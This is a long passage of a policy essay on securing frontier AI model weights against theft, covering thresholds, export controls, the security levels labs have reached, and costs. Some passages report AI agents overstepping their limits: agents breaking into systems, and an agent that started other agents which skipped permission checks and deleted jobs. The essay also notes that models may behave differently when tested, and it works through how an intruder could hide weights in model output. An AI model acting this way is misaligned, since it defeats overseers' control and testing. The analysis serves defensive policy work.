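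If companies can be fined for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the four dangers listed in the European code: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went further than the law requires. Regulators may therefore find the less ambitious document easier to enforce.

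SB 53 also does little about thefts that have already happened. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. By then, most of the opportunity to prepare has gone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. New York then redrafted the act to largely follow California's law. Like that law, it now defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

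Legislators use computing power and revenue because they are easy to check, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. By then, a model with the same dangerous capability would fall below California's threshold but stay above Europe's. A revenue test similarly puts lighter requirements on a small company with a dangerous model than on a large one with a harmless model. These tests work reasonably well for deciding who has to write a framework, provided the framework then bases security requirements on what the model can do.

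### Where thresholds fail

A threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to judge whether a model has crossed it. Many tests stop being useful once every new model scores close to full marks, because they can no longer show how much more dangerous the latest one is. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

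A developer can also underestimate a model's capabilities by not testing it thoroughly enough. Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought this had probably had little effect on its conclusions. A determined thief would use those techniques and could spend months finding others. More recent models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Anthropic's current policy acknowledges.

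Even an accurate test may come too late, because strong security can take years to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs two years to reach SL4, that its tests can predict a dangerous capability six months before a model acquires it, and that a public model matches the closed one nine months after that. If the developer started work on SL4 when the tests gave the warning, it would finish 18 months after its model became dangerous and nine months after anyone could download an equivalent. It would have to either pause training for 18 months or leave the model inadequately protected for the entire nine months when protecting it mattered.

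To avoid this, a developer has to start building based on a forecast. Anthropic's original policy included a safety margin, under which tests were supposed to detect a dangerous capability before a model reached six times the effective compute. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not good enough to support a precise margin. Google's alert thresholds serve the same purpose without a fixed number.

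Models that outsiders can't use get the least reliable scrutiny. Google formally assesses a model's capabilities before its first release outside the company, although it may also test earlier versions. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic would therefore not have to report on an internal model that was much better than its public models at designing pathogens but posed no greater risk in those two areas, though it could do so voluntarily. A threshold meant to prevent theft has to apply before release, during training, when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

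## Why danger, and not commercial or strategic value, sets the level of security

Capability thresholds are based on the idea that a model's dangers should decide how well its developer guards it. A company could instead rank its models by how much money it would lose if someone stole them, and a government could rank them by how much each adds to the country's lead over its rivals. A ranking by danger would often put the same model at the top as these two. The reasons for preferring danger concern who suffers from a theft, what strong security costs, when it can end, and whether other countries could accept the same rule.

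### Who pays for a theft

A company that loses an ordinary trade secret bears most of the loss itself, so it has good reason to spend a sensible amount on protection. But if someone uses a stolen AI model to make a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 2% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and could halve that chance by spending another $50 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, the extra security would save it an expected $10 million a year, much less than the security costs. If a theft would also do an expected $20 billion of harm to everyone else, the same security would save them an expected $200 million a year. The total benefit to society would be more than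 four times the cost of the security, but the company would still lose money by paying for it.

The company might not even lose the $1 billion. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company could be hacked without the public ever finding out. The hack might then harm its users and national security without the company losing money or reputation.

Courts could make developers pay for the harm, but only as much as they can afford. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would do $30 trillion of damage even if each life were valued at only $1 million, and no company could pay that much. Victims would also have to prove that the attackers had used a stolen model and which developer it was stolen from.

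Competition makes the problem worse. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company that halved its speed for security would soon fall behind, though most security measures slow development far less than that. Each developer might accept strict security if all the others did, but still refuse to go first.

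A commercial owner also has a different idea of how much security is enough. Brundage hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it, which would be enough to deter a rival company. Suppose a biology model cost $500,000 to train and would cost $600,000 to steal. A rival would train its own, but a crime syndicate in RAND's third class of attacker can spend $1 million on one operation and may have nobody who could train such a model, so it would still have reason to steal this one.

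The harm from the spread of dangerous capabilities falls mostly on people outside the company, which is a good reason not to leave security to the owner's judgement. But the loss of a national lead also falls mostly on outsiders, so this isn't a reason to set the level of security by danger rather than national advantage.

### Keeping the strictest measures for a few models

Strong security slows down the people who work under it. Suppose a company has ten research teams and its strictest measures reduce a team's output by a fifth. The company would lose two teams' worth of work if it applied them to every team, but only a fifth of a team's work if it applied them to one. Brundage argues that the sensible question is whether to use very rigorous security sometimes, and how to do it as cheaply as possible. Some traditional measures would be self-defeating if a company used them everywhere.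 For instance, requiring security clearances for all staff would exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on.

People also take rules less seriously when the rules cover everything. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that if the government classifies everything, careless people will ignore the whole system. Similarly, an engineer who needs a colleague's approval to open a harmless model may look for ways around the procedure.

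In practice, the saving is smaller than the example suggests. Projects in the same company share staff, networks and software, so an intruder may get in through a lightly guarded project and move on to a dangerous one. The company therefore needs good ordinary security on every project, but it can reserve isolated networks and staff restrictions for the few models that need them.

Using danger to choose those models also lets the developer reduce its security costs by making a model less dangerous. A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, as in the Deep Ignorance experiment, would have a good argument for cheaper security if the model also stayed harmless even after further training and with access to a search engine. The filtering would not justify cheaper security under a value test, because the model would be worth as much to a thief as before.

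### When protection can end

Each of the three reasons for securing a model's weights implies a different time to relax security. A company loses its commercial reason when the model stops earning money, and a government loses its strategic reason when rival countries have a model as good. The reason based on danger ends when anyone can download a model that can do the same harmful things, or when defences have improved enough that one more copy would make little difference.

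A model can remain dangerous for years after it stops making money. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so it will hold some weights long after the last customer has moved to a newer model. If no public model has matched a retired model's ability to help with biological weapons, the retired model's weights are still dangerous, but it no longer brings in revenue to pay for protecting them.

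A developer has to keep protecting a dangerous model after retiring it, but probably at a small fraction of the earlier cost. Once nobody needs to run the model, the developer can store the weights on disconnected disks in a vault, which stops most kinds of remote theft.

A developer that wants to relax its security will be tempted to decide too early that the danger has passed. It should have to show that it has passed for each dangerous ability separately, because a single overall comparison with public models is misleading. Even so, outsiders can check a claim that a public model is equally dangerous by testing that model, while a government's claim that its country still needs an advantage is much harder for them to check.

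### A rule that rival countries could share

National advantage gives every country a reason to guard its own models and to steal other countries'. An American official who cared only about the American lead would have no reason to want a Chinese laboratory's unreleased weights kept safe. But if that laboratory had a model that could help novices make a virus, a theft from its servers would endanger Americans as much as a theft from a company in California. If danger sets the level of security, both developers should protect equally dangerous models equally well.

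Nuclear security provides a precedent. Brundage notes that countries with better controls on their nuclear weapons help others protect theirs, because almost nobody benefits when weapons go missing. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worked with Russia to secure weapons that had been built to attack the United States, and American leaders could see the point of this without wanting a strong Russia.

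The same cooperation would be harder for AI. Better security at a Chinese laboratory would keep out American spies as well as criminals, and American officials may want those spies to find out what the laboratory is building. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules for frontier developers, including the evidence developers must provide, so that governments don't compete to have the weakest rules. Governments could agree on such rules without helping to secure one another's laboratories.

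A shared rule would also do little to stop a developer's own government from demanding a copy of the model for a weapons programme, because weight security only limits how many others get it.

### Six cases where the rationales disagree

Danger, commercial value and national advantage may all justify strong security for a new flagship model, but in other cases they justify different levels of protection. The table shows the level each would support if it were the only reason for guarding the model.

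| Case | Danger | Commercial value | National advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable model with no dangerous capability | Ordinary good practice | Strong, up to what a theft would cost the owner | Strong if important industries depend on the lead |
| Retired model above a capability threshold | Strong until public models match it or defences catch up | Little | Little once rivals have something better |
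| Small biology model with no market | Strong if it helps people make or design weapons | Almost none | Usually little |
| Model already matched by a public one | Ordinary good practice, if the match covers every dangerous ability | Some, while customers still pay for it | Little |
| Internal version without safeguards | Set by everything the weights can do | Strong if it will become a product | Strong if it speeds up research or military work |
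| Training methods | Usually less than for weights | Very strong | Very strong |

A profitable model might forecast demand for a supermarket chain. If someone stole it, the chain's competitors could plan their orders better, but the public would not be harmed. The owner may still choose to guard it as closely as any other model. But because the owner bears the loss, it can decide how much security the model needs, and a regulator has no reason to require more.

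The small biology model is the opposite case. A university group might train a model on genetic sequences, publish a paper about it and never sell anything. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for such models by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the 10^26 set for most models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

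If such a model could help people redesign a virus, it would need strong protection that a university group probably couldn't afford. The group could remove the most dangerous data before training, ask a better-protected organisation to host the model, or not train it. Public money would do the most good for groups like this, which have no revenue and would capture almost none of the benefits of developing security tools. Brundage wants governments to fund shared security tools, partly because companies don't capture all of those benefits either.

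When a public model has fully matched a closed one, the closed model's owner may still have commercial reasons to secure the weights. Some customers may still prefer its service, and the weights may contain clues to how it trained the model. The owner can pay for the security that protects these interests.

The danger of an internal version depends on what the model can do with its safeguards off. A test version is at least as useful to a thief as the product a company sells, and the thief doesn't have to remove its refusals. Yet the company might regard it as unfinished work and protect it less carefully. In a related point about staff, Anthropic says that developers of models able to automate research must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products.

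### Training methods and weights

Security based on danger would differ most from security based on commercial or strategic value in the case of training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite evidence that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

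At that rate, a thief who stole two years of progress would need only an eighth as much computing. A company that had planned to spend $200 million on computing for a model could train an equally good one for $25 million. An extremist group with $1 million couldn't train the model even at the lower price, but if it stole the weights, it could rent servers and start using the model that day.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Someone who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterward. For this reason, the RAND team considers some methods more strategically valuable than any single model. A company or government concerned with value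 might therefore guard its methods even more closely than its weights.

Some methods are also dangerous in the hands of people with few resources. The RAND report singles out techniques for improving a finished model, such as training it further on a narrow subject or connecting it to other software. These are fairly cheap, so a small group could apply them to a model it had downloaded. If a company discovered a simple way to get expert help with viruses from public models, it would have good reason to guard that discovery as carefully as dangerous weights.

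A stolen training method can also speed up the spread of a capability. Suppose an open-weight developer would have matched a dangerous closed model in seven months, but a stolen method lets it do so in five. The public gets the capability two months early, as if the closed model's weights had leaked at five months. So developers can't ignore the security of their training methods, even where most thieves couldn't use them.

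Methods are much harder to contain. The RAND team held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 ways methods might leak, many of them involving ordinary conversation. Some of the most important ideas in the field would fit in a few sentences. Protecting them against a state would affect almost everything researchers do.

| | What RAND's level 4 for methods adds | What level 5 for methods adds |
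|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals | Completely isolated facilities, built to resist physical attack |
| Staff | Strict travel rules, compulsory holidays and reporting of relationships | Bans on researcher travel and possibly living quarters on site |
| Research | Strict technical barriers between projects | Nobody may work in more than one of the separated areas |

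The last rule is especially awkward, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a company should protect. They observe that when a broad improvement leaks, the company that made it usually loses money, but people disagree about whether society is better or worse off. They say a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Brundage favours a similar division, because protecting a large share of a company's methods would probably cost too much. This division seems about right for a developer concerned with danger, except for the few methods that would make public models much more dangerous.

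### When danger and value rise together

Someone could accept all these verdicts and still think the distinction unimportant, because the six cases are unusual. In the models that matter most, general ability, value and danger increase together. OpenAI's Astra was an important product and also the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold. A model that writes better software for customers will often write better cyberattacks too. If the three rationales nearly always apply to the same models, a developer could get roughly the right result by protecting its most valuable ones.

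For the first months of a flagship model's life, commercial value and danger largely single out the same models for protection. This helps because the company already has its own reasons to pay for part of the security. But the two rationales can justify different levels of security. In the earlier example, the company and the public both lost from the theft, and the company was still unwilling to spend enough on security. The rationales also diverge as the model ages, once it stops earning money or a public model catches up with it. Developers can sometimes weaken the link between commercial value and danger too, for example by filtering their training data.

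Anthropic's threshold for automated research makes danger harder to separate from strategic value. It covers fields, including energy and robotics as well as weapons, in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Preventing a rival from gaining power is normally a strategic aim. If a rival's gain in power counts as a danger, a government could describe almost any advantage it wanted to keep as a matter of safety.

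Anthropic uses the balance of power to identify the capability, but sets the level of security by whether a theft would make a catastrophe more likely. A sudden shift in power could cause a catastrophe by starting a war, with victims on every side. Someone concerned only with national advantage would not object to a disruption that favoured their own country.

This doesn't entirely remove the strategic element. Nobody can reliably tell which shifts in power would lead to war, and officials will tend to find their rivals' gains more alarming than their own. One check is to ask whether the argument would still apply if the countries changed places. An American who thinks it would be catastrophic for China to steal a research model should be able to explain why a Chinese official would be wrong to say the same about the United States, or accept that both countries' models need guarding. If the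 only explanation is that America ought to be ahead, the argument is about national advantage.

The most practical objection is that the highest levels of security can take years to build. A company might therefore do better to protect its most advanced models, whether or not they are dangerous yet.

It makes sense to start building security before it is needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top security levels to plan now for whatever takes longest, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. A company can do this based on a forecast, then wait until a model is close to a threshold before imposing the restrictions that slow research.

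Suppose a secure facility costs $500 million, and there is a 60% chance that the company will have a model dangerous enough to need it by the time it is ready. If the company builds now, it has a 40% chance of wasting the money, so the expected waste is $200 million. If it waits, it has a 60% chance of holding a dangerous model without adequate protection while it builds. Building now is better if the expected harm from that period of weak protection is more than about $333 million, since 60% of $333 million is $200 million. The harm could easily be greater than that under the earlier estimates for a leak that ends a long open-weight lag, but it might not be if the lag is short. The decision to build still depends on danger, but the company has to act on the danger it expects.

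Measures such as computing power are a good basis for a company's forecast because they are available before training starts. A sharp increase in them is a reason to begin testing and planning. They are much less reliable for making the final decision about how much security a model needs, as an American export rule demonstrated.

### The export rule of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Commerce Department introduced the first American export controls on AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the controls on grounds of both danger and strategic value. It warned that advanced models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also cited a law under which national security requires the United States to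 maintain its technological leadership.

Training computation, rather than danger or leadership, determined whether a model came under the rule. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the new controls covered the "parameters", or weights, of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The government would normally approve licences for 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan, and refuse them for everyone else. It also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on controlled chips.

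The bureau chose computing power because it considered this "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Performance isn't the same as danger, though. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the think tank ITIF had already objected to the computing thresholds in an earlier proposal on reporting, calling them a poor standard for determining risk.

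The rule's exclusions came closer to the nonproliferation argument. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule did not control open-weight models. It also did not control closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The controls on a particular model would therefore end once an open-weight model overtook it.

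The rule's detailed wording still relied on computing power. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a closed model escaped control if its developer had used fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the best open model's performance. The rule did not require anyone to compare the two models' dangerous capabilities, such as what they could do with a virus. A closed model built from an open one was also exempt unless its developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, or 25% of a larger total. Outside estimates put all of GPT-4's training at about the first figure. Removing a model's refusals can take far less training, as when people retrained Llama 2 to drop its refusals for about $200.

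The rule gave mixed results on the six cases.

| Case | Result under the January 2025 rule | Does it match the danger test? |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable model with no dangerous capability | Controlled above 10^26 operations | No |
| Retired model above a capability threshold | Controlled if large enough, until open models overtake it | Partly |
| Small biology model with no market | Not controlled | No |
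| Model already matched by a public one | Normally released from control once it is weaker than the best open model | Mostly |
| Internal version without safeguards | Controlled above 10^26 operations | Partly |
| Training methods | Outside the control on weights | Mostly |

The failure to cover the small biology model is the most striking, because the rule's introduction used a similar model as its example of danger. It described a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help people without expertise make weapons. Such a model could be dangerous even if its training used a tiny fraction of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was about twice the size of the largest training run at the time, so according to Perkins Coie the rule covered no existing model.

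The rule did include some security requirements. A company from a partner country could receive controlled weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting. But those standards applied only to weights sent abroad, and they were the same for every model the rule covered. They didn't require an American developer to protect its own copy in the United States, where a thief would usually look first.

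The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the congressional watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. The department had told its staff not to enforce it but hadn't completed the steps needed to repeal it. People often describe the rule as having ended with the announcement, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* does. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that the government planned a formal rescission by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

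The Biden and Trump administrations both appealed to national advantage. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that the country had to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it said it wanted to "maintain global AI dominance", according to GAO. The Biden administration thought restricting exports would protect the American lead, while the Trump administration thought selling more abroad would. Either could be right, but a developer would learn little from their shared goal about how well to guard its weights.

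The Commerce Department instead named particular models in a letter of 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

Naming the models avoided the problem of measuring danger by computing power but didn't explain what the danger was. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence but, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from it which abilities it had to restrict, or what evidence would justify lifting the order. The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce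 Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

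## Whether developers can provide the security the argument demands

The fifth premise is that security can stop the likely thieves at acceptable cost. In late 2026, the leading developers can probably stop most criminals, but not a capable state that targets them. The premise is therefore already fairly close to true for a gang that would sell a stolen model to amateurs, but it is false for now for a state weapons programme, and people disagree about whether developers could change that.

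### Where the leading laboratories stand

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the rating, according to the agency's account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, spoke on the record. Faisal quotes her as saying the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it would take to stop China.

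Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair when applied to the exact rating, because an outsider can't see how well a company watches its most powerful accounts. It might score the company too low, or too high if the controls work worse in practice than on paper. But the objection doesn't matter much for state attackers, because Anthropic has full access to its own systems and reaches the same conclusion. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new exploits. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

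The word "sophisticated" is a little misleading. The previous edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies it to any insider who has or can request access to systems that process the weights, regardless of how much they know about spying.

Both editions list ten main controls, and several are good defences against ordinary criminals. For example, privileged cloud logins expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks, so someone who steals a login can't just use it from home. In the August edition, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't say which six they applied to. The redactions may be sensible, but outsiders have to take the strength of the controls partly on trust.

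Other companies also hold copies of the weights. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that this broke Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage, because a team at Amazon or Google could extract the weights "without too much difficulty", though at great risk to their company's business. Anthropic could respond that Amazon and Google are among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups that its standard didn't require it to resist, but people the author consulted thought this unlikely.

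The post's claim about what cloud companies could do is an inference, and it gives no evidence that one has tried. A cloud company is also unlikely to supply weapons to terrorists. For nonproliferation, the bigger worry is that a gang could bribe a single technician at a cloud provider, since Anthropic can't supervise another company's staff as closely as its own.

A developer also has to protect every copy of a model, because a thief will look for the worst-guarded one. Anthropic supplies the US government with versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. In February, the most capable of these was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also offered commercially. The government's precautions may protect officials' use of the model, but they do little to keep its abilities from spreading if a thief can steal nearly the same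 weights from a commercial server.

### What the record of attacks can show

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. But criminals do attack the industry. Hackers extorted Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with training data. According to *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, a newsletter, a person familiar with the case said that Mercor had paid, though it was unclear whether the hackers would release the data anyway.

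People attack AI companies for customer data, money and free computing as well as for weights, so an attack can reveal a weakness without showing that the attacker wanted a model. The same is true of a break-in at OpenAI in September 2026, which Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, explains was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that a company can fix them. The researchers used a competitor's model to find a way in that OpenAI had missed. An attacker who got into a widely used product would still have to do much more to copy the weights behind it.

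The lack of a known theft is less reassuring if a theft would be unlikely to become public. In 2011, the American company AMSC learned that a Chinese customer, Sinovel, had obtained its wind turbine software when AMSC engineers found a copy running on one of Sinovel's turbines. If a state ran stolen weights in its own data centre, the owner would have no similar chance to find the copy.

The lack of reported thefts is decent evidence that no criminal gang has sold or published a frontier model's stolen weights, but almost no evidence about whether intelligence services have stolen any. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a frontier model's weights have been stolen. If the thieves are criminals who sell or publish what they take, a theft might have a 90% chance of becoming public, and hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 2%.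 If the thieves are spies whose successful thefts have only a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

A developer might detect a theft that the public never hears about, but the way Anthropic learned of other failures is not encouraging. It learned from an outside tip that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission, and The Next Web reports that the route they used had been open for several weeks. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its agents' break-ins. Rep. Casar's office objects in its *Anthropic follow up letter* that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

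A third case, from the August risk report, came closer to the most sensitive machines. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had vanished. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so theft through a similar lapse might have gone unnoticed.

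None of these incidents involved access to weights, which Anthropic restricts and monitors more heavily than ordinary work, so they are weak evidence about whether it would notice a theft. But they suggest that a developer's statement that it has seen no theft should count for less than the same statement from a company that usually finds its own problems.

### What levels 4 and 5 would require

Moving from SL3 to SL4 mostly reduces how many people and programs the developer has to trust. At SL3, software and approval rules keep staff away from the weights, so an administrator who controls the software, or an intruder who takes over the administrator's account, may still reach them. Hardware can block much of this access. For example, some processors can keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, and unlock them only for software the developer has approved. A technician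 who opened the machine couldn't read the weights.

Level 5 adds an isolated network and protection against attackers who might tamper with equipment before it arrives or spend years placing someone inside the company. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen named similar changes, including isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Mehta notes that these changes could also slow model development.

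| Change | Main threat it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that unlocks weights only for approved software | Corrupt administrators, cloud technicians and intruders with their privileges | New equipment, and a review each time staff change software that handles the weights |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Copying the whole file | Slow transfers between sites, so fewer sites can share a model |
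| Isolated network | Remote attack | No direct downloads, outside tools or remote work on the weights |
| Vetting of staff and suppliers | Planted employees and tampered equipment | Fewer people to hire, fewer companies to buy from and long delays |

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of the total cost of either level. Anthropic's figure of 5.2% of staff on security-related work was for ASL-3, which isn't designed to stop states. Lost time is probably a greater burden than the expense. If the restrictions slowed a laboratory's research by 10%, it would fall a little over a month behind unrestricted rivals each year. At 25%, it would fall three months behind each year, about the current gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable one.

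AI agents make some older precautions more labor-intensive. Suppose agents start 500 jobs a day that need access to the weights, and two people each spend five minutes approving every job. The approvals would take about 83 hours of staff time a day, which is a full day's work for about ten people. A company could let another AI model approve the jobs, but then it would have to secure that model as well.

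People may also approve requests too easily. In its February risk report, Anthropic examined how well its employees checked commands before its coding agents ran them. The checks seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and employees had come to expect that. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights could fail in the same way.

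Stronger security can also conflict with other kinds of safety work. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need much closer access to it than customers do. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. Each evaluator with that access would be another insider to vet. A developer can reduce the conflict by letting evaluators run their tests inside the secure system and take away only the results, but this slows the work and makes the evaluators more dependent on the company they are checking.

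Developers can clearly tolerate some delay. thezvi notes that OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that the United States did not lose to China as a result. Two weeks is a short test, though, and the slowdown from level 5 would last as long as the restrictions did.

### Whether a determined state can be stopped

Many people in security, including some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024, think a great power will eventually get any file it wants badly enough. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. RAND added that reaching SL5 would probably require government help.

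In the same week as the *Financial Times* story, *The New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, to get into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this either, and China has historically denied such accusations. If the report is true, it seems to support the pessimists, because organisations with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company failed to keep the hackers out.

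Brundage thinks that protecting weights is feasible, even though protecting all of a laboratory's knowledge is not. The CIA and FBI case is also limited evidence about weights, because they differ from ordinary secrets. An intelligence agency's network has to let many people read and send documents all day, and a spy may need only a few pages. Very few employees need to move a complete set of weights, and a thief has to get nearly all of a very large file.

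Restricting the data that can leave a developer's servers could make model weights much slower to steal. Suppose a group of servers runs a two-terabyte model and can send out only the model's answers, which total 10 billion tokens a day, or about 40 gigabytes of text. An intruder inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, but if they could use only 1% of the output without anyone noticing, copying all the weights would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

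By the same calculation, a very large service is less protected. If a hundred times as much output left through one connection, stealing the weights would take 50 days, or less than two weeks if the thief compressed them to a quarter of their size. A developer would therefore do better to divide its servers into many small groups, each with its own output limit, so that an intruder who controlled one group would still need years. The developer would also have to make sure there was no second connection and guard against someone carrying out the disks.

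That is a good technical reason to think Brundage could be right, but it is far from proof. The limits would have to hold in every building where the model runs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.

"States" is also too broad a category. RAND's fourth class of attacker covers many intelligence agencies, while its fifth covers only the top priorities of a few governments. A developer that reached SL4 but never SL5 might still keep a dangerous model from most governments. If 30 states wanted a model for a weapons programme and could defeat SL3, but only three could defeat SL4, moving from SL3 to SL4 would remove 27 potential holders. Those numbers are invented, but SL4 would exclude most interested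 states whenever the weaker ones outnumber the strongest. This would help a lot with a capability that becomes more dangerous with each added holder, though it would not satisfy someone mainly concerned with keeping the model from China.

Government help would probably matter most at the upper levels. According to Mehta, Rosen wants companies to have classified assessments of the threats they face and access to specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic's own plans suggest that existing methods may not be enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises "moonshot" security research, some of it possibly unconventional, before the company's models can automate AI research.

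### Should a developer train a model it cannot secure?

If security can't stop the likely thief, a developer can still prevent the theft by not making the model. AI companies have endorsed versions of this idea. METR found in 2025 that developers' safety policies included conditions for halting development if their protections fell short. Anthropic has since weakened its version.

A developer that stops alone may achieve little. Suppose a company would need 18 months to secure a new model, and its closest rival would train an equally dangerous one in three months. Pausing alone would delay the capability by only three months, while the delay would be the full 18 if every developer that could build such a model waited for adequate security. The case for not training is therefore much stronger as a rule for the industry than as a demand on one company.

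Even a three-month lead can matter, because during that time stealing the leading company's model would be the only way for anyone else to get the capability. Training the model without adequate security could also give it to the rival's government early. A leader that says its own restraint would be pointless is assuming that its rivals will catch up quickly without stealing its model.

A company has less drastic options than not training a model at all. It could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, or train the model at one isolated site and keep it off commercial cloud platforms until the security is ready. Keeping a model from customers isn't enough by itself. Anthropic doesn't sell Model 2, but thezvi complains that the company still protects the model's weights only to the ASL-3 standard.

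A rule against training would currently apply to fairly few dangers. It fits a model that could help a state design a new pathogen, because existing defences couldn't stop the likely thief and the harm could be permanent. It fits much less well where the main danger is an amateur copying a known weapon, because the amateur can't steal the weights and the people who might steal them for the amateur are mostly criminals.

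### What partial security achieves against criminals and terrorists

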